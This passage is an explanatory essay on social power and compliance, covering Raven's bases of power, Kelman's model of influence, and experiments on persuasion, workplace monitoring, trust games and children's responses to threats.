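A doctor wants a patient with high blood pressure to take a tablet every morning, but the patient feels well and dislikes medicines. *The “Handling” of power in the physician-patient encounter* notes that physicians have legitimate, referent and expert power over patients, who rely on them for care. The doctor could also use the other three bases, which are reward, coercion and information.

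The doctor could use coercion by threatening to drop her from the practice unless she takes the tablets. But she could collect the prescription every month and throw the tablets away, so the doctor would need a way to check. Some tuberculosis programs have health workers watch patients swallow their pills. *Does directly observed therapy improve tuberculosis treatment?* found very little high-quality evidence that this cures more patients than letting them take the pills by themselves. *Digital adherence technology to improve medication adherence in tuberculosis patients*, which pooled 19 trials with more than 10,000 patients, found that the odds of taking the medicine properly were almost three times as high with digital tools as with direct observation. Some of those tools, such as video observation and sensors that patients swallow, also monitor patients. But text-message reminders worked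 too, which suggests that some patients miss doses because they forget, and threats would do little to prevent that.

The doctor could reward the patient with a voucher for every empty packet. The patient would then make sure that the doctor saw the packets, but she could earn the vouchers by emptying the medicine into the sink instead of taking it.

The doctor could also rely on legitimate power and simply tell her to take the tablet. One patient in *Polypharmacy and Quality of Life Among Dialysis Patients*, an interview study of people with kidney failure, took medicines because "the doctor ordered me to". She might also comply out of another obligation, perhaps because the doctor once came in on a Sunday to see her son, because she feels bad about missing three appointments, or because the doctor needs her help to meet a practice target. A patient who complies for such reasons takes the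 tablet at home with nobody watching. But these reasons have nothing to do with her arteries, and she may stop when she feels she has done her share.

Referent power might influence a patient if the doctor mentions taking the same tablet. A patient who admires the doctor may then see taking it as something sensible people do. If she moves to another town and dislikes her new doctor, she may stop taking the tablet.

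With expert power, a patient takes a medicine because her doctor says it is right for her and she believes it. One dialysis patient said, "Doctors know better than I do." A patient who complies for this reason may stop taking the medicine if a specialist disagrees. If she reads that the manufacturer paid for her doctor's trip to a conference, she may become more suspicious of the medicine than if a stranger had recommended it.

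Finally, the doctor could explain that high blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke but usually causes no symptoms, so feeling well is little evidence that the patient's blood pressure is normal. The doctor lends her a cuff to use at home. She writes down her readings for a few weeks before starting the tablets and a few weeks after, and sees the upper figure fall from around 160 to around 148. She would still have this evidence if the doctor retired. She has taken the link with strokes on trust, so some of this is expert power, but she has seen for herself that the tablets lower her blood pressure. Patients who have their own reason to take a medicine may take it even if they dislike it. With one exception, the dialysis patients who resented their medicines took them anyway, because they felt they couldn't live without them.

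Raven's scheme predicts that these six cases will come apart when the doctor stops checking, or when the patient's opinion of the doctor changes.

| Base | Does her compliance depend on the doctor? | Does the doctor need to check? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes, on the doctor continuing to pay or praise her | Yes, but she has a reason to supply proof, real or faked | The vouchers stop, or she can get them without taking the tablets |
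| Coercive | Yes, on the doctor's power to punish her | Yes, and she has a reason to hide what she does | The doctor drops the threat, or she is sure that nobody will find out |
| Legitimate | Yes, on the doctor's right to direct her or claim on her help | No | The doctor leaves the post or oversteps it, or she feels that she has paid her debt |
| Referent | Yes, on her wish to be like the doctor | No, unless what she wants is the doctor's approval | She stops admiring the doctor, or the doctor gives up the tablets |
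| Expert | Yes, on her trust in the doctor's knowledge and honesty | No | She loses that trust, finds an expert she trusts more, or learns enough to judge for herself |
| Informational | No, once she understands the reasons and believes them | No | She meets better evidence, forgets the reasons, or finds that something else matters more to her |

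## Kelman's three processes and their experimental tests

Raven began with the sources of power and worked out what kind of compliance each should produce. The psychologist Herbert Kelman began by asking how deeply influence changes people and how long the change lasts. In the 1950s he developed a model in which people accept influence through compliance, identification or internalization. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) traces the model to an experiment with comic books that he ran for his doctorate.

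### Comic books and movie passes

Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, tried to change what seventh-graders in New Haven, Connecticut, thought of comics. The 246 children had to judge whether jungle stories such as Tarzan or stories about fantastic heroes such as Superman made better reading for younger children. Kelman expected most of them to prefer the hero stories. A speaker told each class why jungle stories were better, and the children then wrote two short essays giving their opinions.

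The classes differed in what a child could win by agreeing with the speaker. Every class heard that a publisher would give a copy of *Huckleberry Finn* to anyone who wrote in favor of the hero comics, and some classes heard of no other reward. In the classes under weak pressure, the speaker offered passes to a movie of *Huckleberry Finn* for good essays in favor of jungle stories. But he had only five passes per class, and a child who tried for one gave up the free book. In the classes under strong pressure, he promised the book and the movie to everyone who wrote in favor of jungle stories, and added that they would miss lessons to watch it.

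A day or two before the talk, and again a week later, another experimenter had the children rate six stories of each kind from 0 to 4, without mentioning the talk. Kelman subtracted each child's total for the hero stories from the total for the jungle stories and measured how far the difference had moved toward the speaker's view.

| Pressure to agree | Wrote both essays in favor of jungle stories | Average change in attitude |
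|---|---|---|
| None beyond the talk | 32 of 76 (42%) | 0.73 |
| Weak | 49 of 72 (68%) | 4.52 |
| Strong | 61 of 76 (80%) | 2.56 |

A change of 4.52 is equivalent to a child moving four or five of the twelve stories one step each toward the speaker's view. Strong pressure produced the most agreement in the essays, but weak pressure changed opinions more. Even among children who had defended the heroes, opinions moved toward the speaker's view by 2.11 under weak pressure, whereas they moved away from it by 1.07 under strong pressure.

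The difference in attitude change between weak and strong pressure fell just short of statistical significance (p < 0.07), but became significant (p < 0.03) when Kelman adjusted for the different numbers of children who had conformed. He also had to assign whole classes to each level of pressure, with only three classes per level, so a few unusual classes could have affected the result.

Kelman had several explanations for the pattern. Children competing for five passes may have worked harder on their arguments and convinced themselves. Having to choose between a certain book and a possible movie may have made them think about both sides. Under strong pressure, children may have felt that the speaker was bribing them, and resented it. Raters who didn't know which group had written each essay judged the conforming essays to be better when they were written under weak pressure. Children under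 strong pressure reported more distracting or contrary thoughts while writing, and they found the speaker less friendly even though he had promised them all a prize. These findings fit all of Kelman's explanations, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the pressure and how much from the competition.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about coercion, because nobody threatened the children. In Raven's terms, Kelman compared two uses of reward power. Strong pressure changed the children's attitudes somewhat more than the talk alone did, but the difference was not significant and vanished after the adjustment for conformity. In every group, the children who wrote what the speaker wanted changed more than those who didn't. Kelman could not tell whether writing the essay had changed them or the more persuadable children had been more willing to write it.

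### Between obeying and believing

Kelman first explained such results with two categories, public conformity and private acceptance. He became dissatisfied with them after looking at religious converts and people who had gone through "thought reform", or brainwashing. Their beliefs had actually changed, but the new beliefs had not become part of their own values and needed constant outside support. Kelman therefore added identification between the other two processes.

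Surface compliance occurs when the target wants a favorable reaction from the agent. Identification occurs when she wants to maintain a relationship with the agent that is part of how she sees herself. Internalization occurs when she accepts the influence because it fits her values. Which process is likely depends on what the target cares about in the situation, what gives the agent power, and how the agent gets her to choose one course over the others.

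| | Surface compliance | Identification | Internalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the target cares about | How the agent will react | Her relationship or role | Her own values |
| What gives the agent power | Control of means: things she needs | Attractiveness: qualities that make the relationship desirable | Credibility: expertise and trustworthiness |
| What the agent does | Limits her choices | Shows her what the role requires | Shows her a better way to get what she values |
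| When the behavior appears | The agent can observe it | The relationship is on her mind | Her values bear on the matter |
| What ends it | It no longer affects her rewards or punishments | It no longer serves the relationship | She finds a better way to serve her values |

Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier example also keeps the accounts of her sister's bakery. If she adopted the new computer system out of fear of dismissal, she will use it where the manager can check. If she adopted it to be a good member of the manager's team, she will use it at the office even when she is alone there. At the bakery she may go back to paper, because she isn't thinking of herself as part of the team. If she adopted it because she hates losing invoices, she has the same reason to use it in both places.

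Kelman calls a relationship salient when it is on the target's mind. Salience adds to Raven's account because the bookkeeper can admire the manager as much as ever and still go back to paper at the bakery when the relationship is not on their mind.

Internalization gives the agent less control than the name may suggest. Kelman expects internalized behavior to be more flexible and idiosyncratic because it interacts with the target's other values, which may sometimes override it. A bookkeeper who cares about lost invoices has a good reason to abandon the new system if it starts losing them too, whatever the manager wants.

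### Four speakers and three questionnaires

The comic-book experiment came before Kelman's model, so it could not test most of the model. *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) reported the first experiment designed to test it. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Depending on the tape, the speaker came across as having control over means, as attractive, as credible, or, in the control group, as low in all three.

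Each student then answered three questionnaires. For one, the students had the speaker in mind and the speaker could find out their answers. For another, they had the speaker in mind but the speaker could not find out their answers. For the third, neither was true. The model predicts that a speaker who controls means will affect only the answers the speaker could find out. An attractive speaker will affect the answers whenever students have the speaker in mind, and a credible speaker will affect all three sets. Kelman reports that the answers followed this pattern.

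The experiment was fairly small. The meta-analysis of source credibility by Kumkale and colleagues lists 51 students in the group that heard the credible speaker and 51 in a low-credibility group, presumably the control group. If the other two groups were about as large, roughly 200 students took part. Students who heard the credible speaker initially agreed with the message more than the low-credibility group did, by 0.42 standard deviations. Eleven days later, with 43 students left in each group, the difference was 0.20.

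That later figure matters because lasting influence distinguishes internalization in the model. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.60, so the credible speaker's advantage may have disappeared, but the interval for the decline also includes zero, so the advantage may not have shrunk. With so few students, the comparison cannot show whether the advantage lasted. The questionnaire without salience was probably also the last one, in which case forgetting could explain some of what Kelman attributed to the speaker not being on the students' minds.

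In a 1960 experiment, Kelman varied the reasons a taped message gave for supporting a new science education program. In one version, groups the participants looked up to supported the program and groups they disliked opposed it. Another version explained how the program would promote personal responsibility, a value Kelman considered important to the participants. He expected the first version to produce identification and the second to produce internalization.

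Several measures supported Kelman. People who had heard how the program served their values depended less on being reminded of the speaker. Their new attitudes were more flexible and complex, and people applied them more readily to other issues. But the two versions differed in content, not in how expert the speaker seemed. The result therefore supports the idea, which Raven shared, that relevant reasons produce lasting change, and does not show what an expert can achieve without giving such reasons.

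Kelman never ran the series of experiments he had planned for the model. His 192-page essay on it won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1956, and he signed a contract to turn it into a book. He then decided the book needed more experiments and theory, but other projects took over and it remained unpublished. Researchers have kept using the model, especially in applied work, but its popularity is not a good measure of how thoroughly it has been tested.

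### Matching the processes to the six bases

Kelman describes his approach as closely linked to Lewin's field theory, which French and Raven also drew on to define power. The two schemes agree about most of the bases of power.

| Base | Closest process in Kelman's model | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and coercive | Surface compliance | Kelman doesn't separate the two |
| Legitimate | Identification with a role | People may also obey authority through the other two processes |
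| Referent | Identification with a person or group | Kelman adds that the relationship must be on the target's mind |
| Expert | Internalization | Raven holds that the change still depends on the expert |
| Informational | Internalization | Kelman treats reasons as a technique, not as a source of power |

Reward and coercion are the bases that best match Kelman's compliance process, which depends on control of means. Those means can be psychological as well as material, and Kelman counts seeking approval or avoiding disapproval as surface compliance. This corresponds to the personal forms of reward and coercive power that Raven later added.

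Identification comes in two forms, which correspond roughly to referent and legitimate power. A target may want to be like the agent, or she may want to do her part in a relationship between two different roles, such as employee and manager or patient and doctor. A bookkeeper who follows the manager's procedure because that is what a good employee does is identifying with her role, although Raven would call the manager's power legitimate.

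Legitimate power doesn't always work through roles, so knowing that power is legitimate isn't enough to predict what kind of compliance it will produce. Kelman later distinguished people's orientations to a political system's rules, their roles in it and its values, and linked these to compliance, identification and internalization. For example, two citizens may accept the same government's right to tax them, one because he sees paying taxes as part of being a citizen and the other because she believes in what the taxes pay for. Kelman found that the orientations predict different attitudes toward authority and different readiness to obey.

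Kelman's list of what gives an agent power contains only qualities of the agent and resources the agent controls. An argument is neither, so the list has no separate entry for informational power. Kelman instead treats giving good reasons as something an agent does to show the target how to get more of what she already values. In his model, an expert who gives reasons therefore has the same source of power as an expert who only announces a conclusion. Raven would say that the first has informational power as well as expert power.

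The two schemes conflict over the influence of experts. Kelman expects credibility to lead to internalization, after which the target no longer needs the agent. Raven expects a change that rests on an expert's word to last only while the target trusts the expert. Kelman's model also requires the target to be thinking about her values and to see a new way of serving them, which narrows the disagreement. A trusted doctor meets all these conditions by explaining to a patient who fears a stroke how a tablet prevents one, and Raven would agree that the resulting belief can outlast the patient's trust in the doctor. They differ over how much of the lasting effect comes from the doctor's credibility and how much from the explanation.

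Kelman's 1958 experiment can't show whether the speaker's credibility or the arguments made the change in opinion last. Kumkale and colleagues accepted only experiments in which the message contained arguments, so the students must have heard arguments as well as a credible speaker. They may have listened more carefully because the speaker seemed credible, then kept their new opinions because they remembered the arguments.

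### Trusting the source or weighing the arguments

Later research on persuasion separated the influence of sources from that of arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished between people who examine a message's arguments and people who save effort with a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right" or "I tend to agree with people I like". She expected people to examine the arguments when their opinion had consequences for them, and the resulting change in opinion to last longer.

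In her first experiment, 183 students read an interview with a university administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to three terms. He gave two or six arguments, and he made himself likable or unlikable by praising or insulting undergraduates. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one. About ten days later, someone phoned them for what seemed to be an unrelated campus survey.

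Among readers who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments changed opinions more than two did, and likability made no significant difference. Among the others, the likable speaker was more persuasive, and the number of arguments made no significant difference. The evidence that the two groups differed is weak, however, because when Chaiken tested directly whether involvement altered the effect of either the arguments or likability, neither result came close to significance (p = 0.24 and 0.25).

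The evidence on persistence is firmer. Uninvolved readers of the likable speaker at first moved 2.59 points toward his view on a 15-point scale, but this shift had shrunk to 1.65 points by the phone call. Involved readers of the same speaker had moved 2.48 points at first and 2.78 by the phone call, which was not a significant change. The speaker's influence lasted longer when readers had a reason to think about what he said.

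In a second experiment, eighty students at the University of Toronto read either one argument from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one, again in favor of three terms. When the change was years away, the likable speaker with one argument moved opinions by 4.68 points, compared with 2.18 for the unlikable speaker with five. When the change might come soon, the unlikable speaker did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Involvement did significantly alter which speaker was more persuasive in this experiment, but Chaiken did not measure whether the opinion changes lasted.

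Kelman could accept most of these results. Likability is closer to what he calls attractiveness than to credibility, and he would expect an attractive speaker's influence to fade when nobody mentions the speaker. Chaiken's readers also thought the likable speaker more expert, so her experiments don't isolate liking either. Kelman thinks his model does not correspond clearly to theories like hers. Still, her results suggest that what the target does with a message can matter more for persistence than the speaker's qualities.

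The meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues tests the effect of credibility itself. Across 53 sets of data from 4,502 people, a credible source had an advantage of 0.35 standard deviations over a noncredible one at first and 0.21 later. The advantage that remained depended on people's earlier opinions and knowledge of the topic. It fell from 0.75 to 0.35 among those with no earlier opinion and little knowledge, and from 0.24 to 0.16 among those with an opinion and a good deal of knowledge.

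Repeating the message also seemed to help the advantage last. Among people without an earlier opinion, it fell from 0.78 to 0.27 when they received the message once, but only from 0.53 to 0.37 when they received it repeatedly. In some experiments, other people read the message without learning anything about its source. Their agreement declined by only 0.07, which was not distinguishable from zero. Arguments without a source therefore kept their effect better than a source's credibility did, at least among people who had little besides credibility to rely on.

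Kelman's best reply would be that internalization requires people to care about the issue, and many of the experiments used topics that meant little to them. When a topic was relevant to people without an earlier opinion, the credible source's advantage was 0.73 at first and 0.76 later. But these figures come from only two data sets, and in both the researchers took the second measurement on the same day as the first. Among people who already had an opinion, the advantage fell from 0.33 to 0.26 on relevant topics and from 0.31 to 0.15 on others. That difference is in the direction Kelman would expect but was not statistically significant.

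One of Kelman's own experiments counts more directly against his theory. *Carl Iver Hovland*, a National Academies Press memoir of Kelman's supervisor at Yale, includes Kelman's recollection of designing a study of the "sleeper effect", in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more convincing over time. He and Hovland published the study in 1953. Kumkale and colleagues calculated that the credible source initially had an advantage of 0.35 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the advantage was 0.75 among people reminded of the source and 0.02 among those not reminded.

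After three weeks, the source's credibility made almost no difference unless something reminded people of the source. In Kelman's model, influence that appears only when people are thinking of the source is a sign of identification, not internalization. The result also fits Raven's view that expert power depends on the target's relation to the expert. It doesn't show whether the gap between the groups closed because people who had believed the credible source changed their minds back or because those who had heard the distrusted source came to accept its arguments.

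Forgetting an expert is also different from learning that the expert was a fraud. In a more direct test, an expert would give some people a conclusion with reasons and others the conclusion alone. Everyone would later be shown that the expert's qualifications were false. If Raven is right, mainly the people who heard no reasons should drop the belief. If credibility is enough for internalization, both groups should keep it.

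## How people behave when they are watched and when they are not

Kelman's 1958 experiment used people's opinions to test whether compliance depends on surveillance. Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018) tested a similar idea with money in *How Monitoring Influences Trust*. Their participants knew before each decision whether their partner would find out what they had done.

### Sharing money in monitored and unmonitored rounds

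In the first of their four experiments, 80 anonymous pairs at an American university played a trust game. At the start of each round, the sender received five points, worth 10 cents each, and could pass any number to the receiver. The experimenters quadrupled whatever the sender passed, and the receiver decided how much to give back. If the sender passed two points, for example, the receiver got eight. Giving back four left the sender with seven and the receiver with four. Each pair played at least ten rounds together. After that, every round had an 85% chance of leading to another, so nobody could plan to cheat in the last one.

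The sender is the agent in this game. She can reward a fair receiver by passing points again and punish an unfair one by keeping them, but only if she knows what he did. She found out immediately in monitored rounds, but only after the experiment ended in unmonitored ones.

In about half the pairs, the receiver also knew beforehand whether a round would be monitored. These receivers gave back more than the sender had passed in 88% of monitored rounds but in only 35% of unmonitored ones. Of the 42 receivers whose behavior the researchers could compare, 30 shared more often when the sender could see, and six shared every time.

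The other receivers knew only how likely monitoring was. Those with a 40% chance of being monitored in each round shared in 71% of rounds, and those with an 80% chance shared in 83%. Receivers who knew the schedule shared in 61% of all rounds when monitoring was rare and 75% when it was common, but the difference between known and secret schedules was not statistically significant. Secrecy mainly stopped receivers from saving their good behavior for the rounds that the sender could see.

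The second and third experiments took place in Singapore and used a simpler game. The sender had S$6 and could pass all of it or none. If the sender passed it, the experimenters tripled it to S$18, and the receiver either split this equally or kept everything. Both players knew in advance which rounds the sender could monitor, about 40% of the total. The table gives the results for everyone who knew the schedule.

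| Experiment | Receiver shared, monitored | Receiver shared, unmonitored | Sender passed money, monitored | Sender passed money, unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88% | 35% | 94% | 83% |
| Second, ordinary game | 82% | 23% | 75% | 57% |
| Second, senders also guess what the receiver will do | 86% | 23% | 77% | 54% |
| Third, ordinary game | 85% | 34% | 68% | 47% |
| Third, senders also see how other pairs play | 85% | 26% | 77% | 49% |

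A sender in Singapore who passed her S$6 got back either S$9 or nothing, so she gained on average only if the receiver shared more than two-thirds of the time. Receivers easily exceeded that rate in monitored rounds. In unmonitored rounds they fell far below it, and senders who passed their money lost between S$2.19 and S$3.44 on average.

### Mistaking compliance for trustworthiness

Senders and receivers both knew which rounds were unmonitored, but senders changed their behavior much less in response. Schweitzer and colleagues think that senders mistook compliance under monitoring for a sign of good character. In the first experiment, senders who had not yet seen their partner share passed an average of 2.3 points in unmonitored rounds, while those who had seen it more than 13 times passed over 4.5. In the second, each act of sharing a sender observed made them about 4 percentage points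 more likely to pass money in an unmonitored round, and each betrayal made them about 17 percentage points less likely.

Senders were right to react more strongly to betrayal than to sharing. Suppose a third of receivers would share even in secret. If all the others also share when monitored, seeing a receiver share leaves the chance that he belongs to the honest third at 33%. If one in five of the others keeps the money even when monitored, seeing a receiver share once raises the chance to only 38%. But a receiver who keeps the money while monitored can't belong to the honest third.

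The researchers tried two ways of correcting the senders' judgment. They paid some senders to guess what the receiver would do, and these senders guessed wrong in 45% of unmonitored rounds and 17% of monitored ones. In the unmonitored rounds, 83% of the wrong guesses were too optimistic. Other senders saw a table after every round showing how receivers in other pairs had behaved, including when nobody was monitoring them. Neither group became less willing to pass money in unmonitored rounds.

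Misplaced trust may not fully explain why senders passed money. In the fourth experiment, 117 students imagined playing as the sender. They expected 41% of receivers to share in an unmonitored round, and thought there was a 49% chance that a partner would do so after sharing in three monitored rounds. Both figures are too optimistic but well below two-thirds, so a student with these beliefs who cared only about money in that round should have kept the money. Some senders may have passed it because refusing would have shown distrust and hurt cooperation in later rounds. But in the second experiment, senders' guesses about the receiver were closely related to what they did (a correlation of 0.61), so these beliefs clearly mattered too.

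### Strickland's two workers

An older experiment seems to contradict these results. In Strickland's *Surveillance and trust* (1958), which Schweitzer and colleagues summarize, participants played a supervisor with two fictitious subordinates. The subordinates did similar tasks with similar results, but participants had monitored one of them more. Participants put more trust in the one they had monitored less.

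The results differ because Strickland's supervisors knew how much each worker had produced. The less monitored worker had done well with little supervision, so the obvious explanation was that he wanted to. The other worker might have been just as willing, but his supervisor could also think he had worked because someone was checking. Senders in the trust games never learned during the game what the receiver did in unmonitored rounds, so they could not make this comparison and judged him by the rounds they could see.

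A supervisor who suspects that a worker behaves well only because he is monitored has to stop checking for a while and then look at the results, because monitoring him more can't settle the question.

How obvious the pressure is may also matter. Malhotra and Murnighan found in 2002 that people who saw a partner keep to a binding contract credited the contract, and so didn't trust the partner more. In the trust games, nobody had stated a penalty. A sender could stop passing money, but she might not have seen this as a reason for the receiver's good behavior. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that an explicit threat, such as dismissal for lateness, would make observers more likely to attribute punctuality to the threat.

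### How supervisors with power saw their workers

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes David Kipnis's 1972 experiment, in which 28 business students supervised a worker from a distance in a simulated job. Half of them had explicit power to give raises, deduct pay or transfer the worker. The others had to rely on persuasion.

Supervisors with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them (16%). They also rated their workers lower than supervisors without the powers did, and the more often a supervisor had tried to influence a worker, the less he valued the worker. Supervisors without the powers were almost three times as likely to attribute the worker's effort to the worker's own motivation, whereas those with them tended to attribute it to something external, such as pay. When Kipnis asked whether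 they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, 11 of the 14 supervisors without the powers (79%) were interested, but only 5 of the 14 with them (35%).

Kipnis's supervisors and the senders in the trust games made roughly opposite mistakes. If a supervisor offers a raise and the worker then works hard, the raise looks like the cause, even if the worker would have worked hard anyway. Reward and coercive power can therefore make an agent undervalue willing targets. An agent who thinks people work only for pay has a reason to keep offering it, and so gets little chance to learn otherwise.

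The evidence for this is old and limited. In a small replication for an undergraduate thesis, MacLellan saw no obvious difference in how supervisors with and without powers rated their workers. But his supervisors made only 28 attempts to influence anyone, and those who held powers used them in only one of their 16 attempts. If supervisors' low opinion of workers comes from using rewards and penalties, as Kipnis's results suggest, MacLellan couldn't have found it when hardly anyone used them. He thinks that open use of power may have become less acceptable since 1972.

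Power doesn't always make people inattentive to those below them. In *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, Overbeck and Park (2001) had people exchange emails in high-power and low-power roles. Those in high-power roles were better at telling the others apart, but this advantage could disappear when the task directed their sense of responsibility toward the organization.

### The hidden costs of control

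In the trust games, the experimenters decided which rounds were monitored, so the receiver could not infer from monitoring what the sender thought of him. A worker can draw such an inference when a manager chooses to check on him. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this with a game in which an employer could set a minimum level of performance before a worker decided how much to do. Most workers did less when the employer set a minimum, and most of those who did less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

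Setting a minimum affected the employer's earnings in two opposite ways, because it led some workers to do less but forced lazy workers to do something. In an invented example, seven workers would each do 30 units of work if left alone and three would do nothing, for a total of 210. If the employer sets a minimum of 10 and the seven take offense and drop to 20, the total falls to 170, even though the other three now do 10 each. With a minimum of 25, the total is at least 250 however offended anyone is. A mild minimum can therefore reduce the employer's earnings while a strict one increases them. In the experiment, too, earnings did not steadily rise or fall as the minimum increased.

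In later experiments, control often did less damage. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment four times, and control did not always reduce performance enough to cancel its benefits. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer found that fewer workers cut their effort in response to control online than in a laboratory. But Riener and Wiederhold found that even weak control reduced effort when the two people had social ties, perhaps because distrust hurts more when it comes from someone familiar.

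How people react to control also depends on the reason for it. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of Control*, predicted that fewer people would react badly if control prevented selfishness or theft, and their experiment confirmed it. A cashier may resent a manager who counts only her till. If the manager counts every till because money has gone missing, she can infer much less from the count about what the manager thinks of her. Hofmann and colleagues' results with taxpayers are consistent with this.

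### Control by a manager and by an algorithm

If control does harm because it shows distrust, it should do less harm when no person has chosen it. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) tested this online with 244 workers, each paired with a manager. Nearly all the participants were students. In each of five 90-second rounds, the worker used a mouse to move up to 50 sliders to their exact midpoints. The worker and the manager each earned 12 points for every correct slider.

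Before each round, either the manager or an algorithm decided whether the worker had to meet a minimum, which was 4, 13 or 26 sliders depending on the group. A worker who missed it earned nothing for the round, while the manager still earned the usual points. The algorithm chose at random, but participants did not know how it worked.

Workers with a human manager placed 2.4 more sliders when the manager set a minimum than when the manager left them free (the average was about 28). When the algorithm decided, a minimum made no detectable difference. How high the minimum was didn't matter in either case.

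The estimates for all four situations do not support the conclusion that people work harder for a human boss. The table shows these estimates relative to workers whom a human manager had left free.

| Who decided | No minimum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 0 (baseline) | +2.4 sliders |
| Algorithm | +2.1 sliders | +2.3 sliders |

Workers who had to meet a minimum did equally well whether a manager or the algorithm had set it. Those whose human manager set no minimum did worse than everyone else, which is the opposite of what one would expect if workers respond to trust by working harder. These comparisons are uncertain because the difference between how workers responded to managers and to the algorithm narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058), and data from the first round alone showed no effect of control. Managers also chose when to impose a minimum,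 so the rounds with one may have differed in other ways from the rounds without one.

The payment rule may explain why control had no hidden cost here. A worker who punished a distrustful manager by leaving a slider undone would have lost 12 points too. In Kosfeld and Falk's game, effort reduced the worker's own earnings, so a worker could retaliate by cutting effort and still earn more.

Control did damage trust. After the slider task, each worker received 100 points and could send any number of them to the same manager. The experimenters tripled what the worker sent, and the manager could return some or keep it all. Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything, although control had no detectable effect on the amount they sent. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found no difference between workers controlled by a manager and those controlled by the algorithm. Only 23 workers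 sent nothing, so the result depends on the choices of a few people. If it holds, managers lost trust because of decisions an algorithm had made for them, and they got no better work in return.

Workers' ratings of their own motivation were a poor guide to how much work they did. Those with a human manager rated their motivation at 3.4 out of 5 when there was a minimum and 4.0 when there wasn't, but they placed more sliders when there was one. Those managed by the algorithm gave almost the same rating in both cases. A manager who went by the ratings would have dropped the minimum, while one who looked only at the number of sliders would have kept it and missed the loss of trust.

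### From games to workplaces

The trust games provide good evidence that visibility by itself can change behavior. The same receiver faced the same sender under the same rules, and shared far less often when the sender couldn't see. This doesn't mean that two-thirds of employees would cheat whenever the supervisor leaves, because the receivers owed their anonymous partners almost nothing. The sender had no position entitling her to the money, and the receiver had no reason to admire her or trust her expertise. The games therefore test reward and coercive power with the other bases almost absent. Even so, receivers shared in roughly a quarter to a third of unmonitored rounds, presumably out of fairness.

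Workplaces also differ from the games in ways that could make monitoring more or less effective. An employee can lose a job or a reputation, while a student in an experiment risks a few dollars. Managers, like Strickland's supervisors, can often inspect finished work that they didn't watch anyone do, which should protect them from the senders' mistake. Inspection may not protect them where results are hard to see. Schweitzer and colleagues give the example of call centers, where supervisors listen to only a small fraction of calls. If the operators know which calls those are, the supervisor may learn very little about the rest.

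Research on real monitoring systems is less encouraging for employers than the slider experiment. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling summarize three reviews of electronic monitoring, by Siegel and colleagues (2022), Ravid and colleagues (2023) and König (2025), which found more stress but no consistent improvement in performance. Few of the underlying studies followed workers over time or used well-tested measures, so monitoring may help in some workplaces without the averages showing it. In *‘Put Your Hands Where My Eyes Can See’*, Payne analyzed 158 book-length studies of workplaces, covering surveillance by supervisors, electronic systems, coworkers and customers, and found that workers neither accepted it wholeheartedly nor resisted it everywhere.

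Averages can also miss changes in behavior that nobody is measuring. Belot and Schröder (2016), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of the students' work for mistakes. Checking improved the quality of the work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. But the students whose work was checked became much less punctual, whether the penalties were harsh or mild. Theft stayed the same, with about 10% of the students stealing coins. Belot and Schröder think the students retaliated against an employer who distrusted them by coming late, which the employer wasn't penalizing.

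## What remains when a threat or penalty is withdrawn

After an unmonitored round in the trust games, the sender would soon be able to see the receiver's choices again. Withdrawing a threat permanently is a harder test of whether compliance lasts. If the bookkeeper switched to the new computer system only to keep her job, she should go back to paper once the manager promises that nobody will lose a job over it. But she may have come to like the system, or she may resent the threat so much that she is less willing to use the system than if nobody had threatened her.

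### The forbidden toy

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, looked for such changes in 22 children, aged about four, at the Harvard Preschool. An experimenter the children knew well showed each child five toys, including a battery-powered tank and a fire engine. He ranked the toys by holding them up two at a time and asking which one the child would rather play with. He put the child's second-favorite toy on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes to watch through a one-way mirror.

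In the mild threat, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child played with the toy. In the severe threat, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Every child heard both threats, about 45 days apart and in random order. No child played with the forbidden toy after either threat, though one or two touched it. Both threats worked even when the children had no sign that anyone was watching, but they may have expected him to find out.

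After he returned, the experimenter let the child play briefly with all the toys and then repeated the ranking.

| | Toy rose in the ranking | Toy stayed second | Toy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (22 children) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat (11 children) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Aronson and Carlsmith added the third row to check whether a severe threat makes a toy more attractive, as the first two rows might suggest. Several weeks after the second session, the experimenter repeated the procedure with half the children, but he took the second-ranked toy with him instead of forbidding it. The toy still became more popular, perhaps because the children had grown bored with the other four or because he had drawn attention to it. So the severe threat seems to have left the children wanting the toy about as much as they would have without any threat. After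 the mild threat, the toy lost appeal for eight children, even though the procedure itself tended to make it more popular.

The children's response to the severe threat looks like surface compliance, because they obeyed without any change in what they wanted. But the mild threat was also coercive, and it did change what some of them wanted. The mild threat was purely personal coercion, in Raven's terms, because it relied on the disapproval of someone the children had been playing with for weeks. The severe threat added the loss of the toys, so the difference in results may reflect the kind of threat as well as its strength.

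### The smallest threat that works

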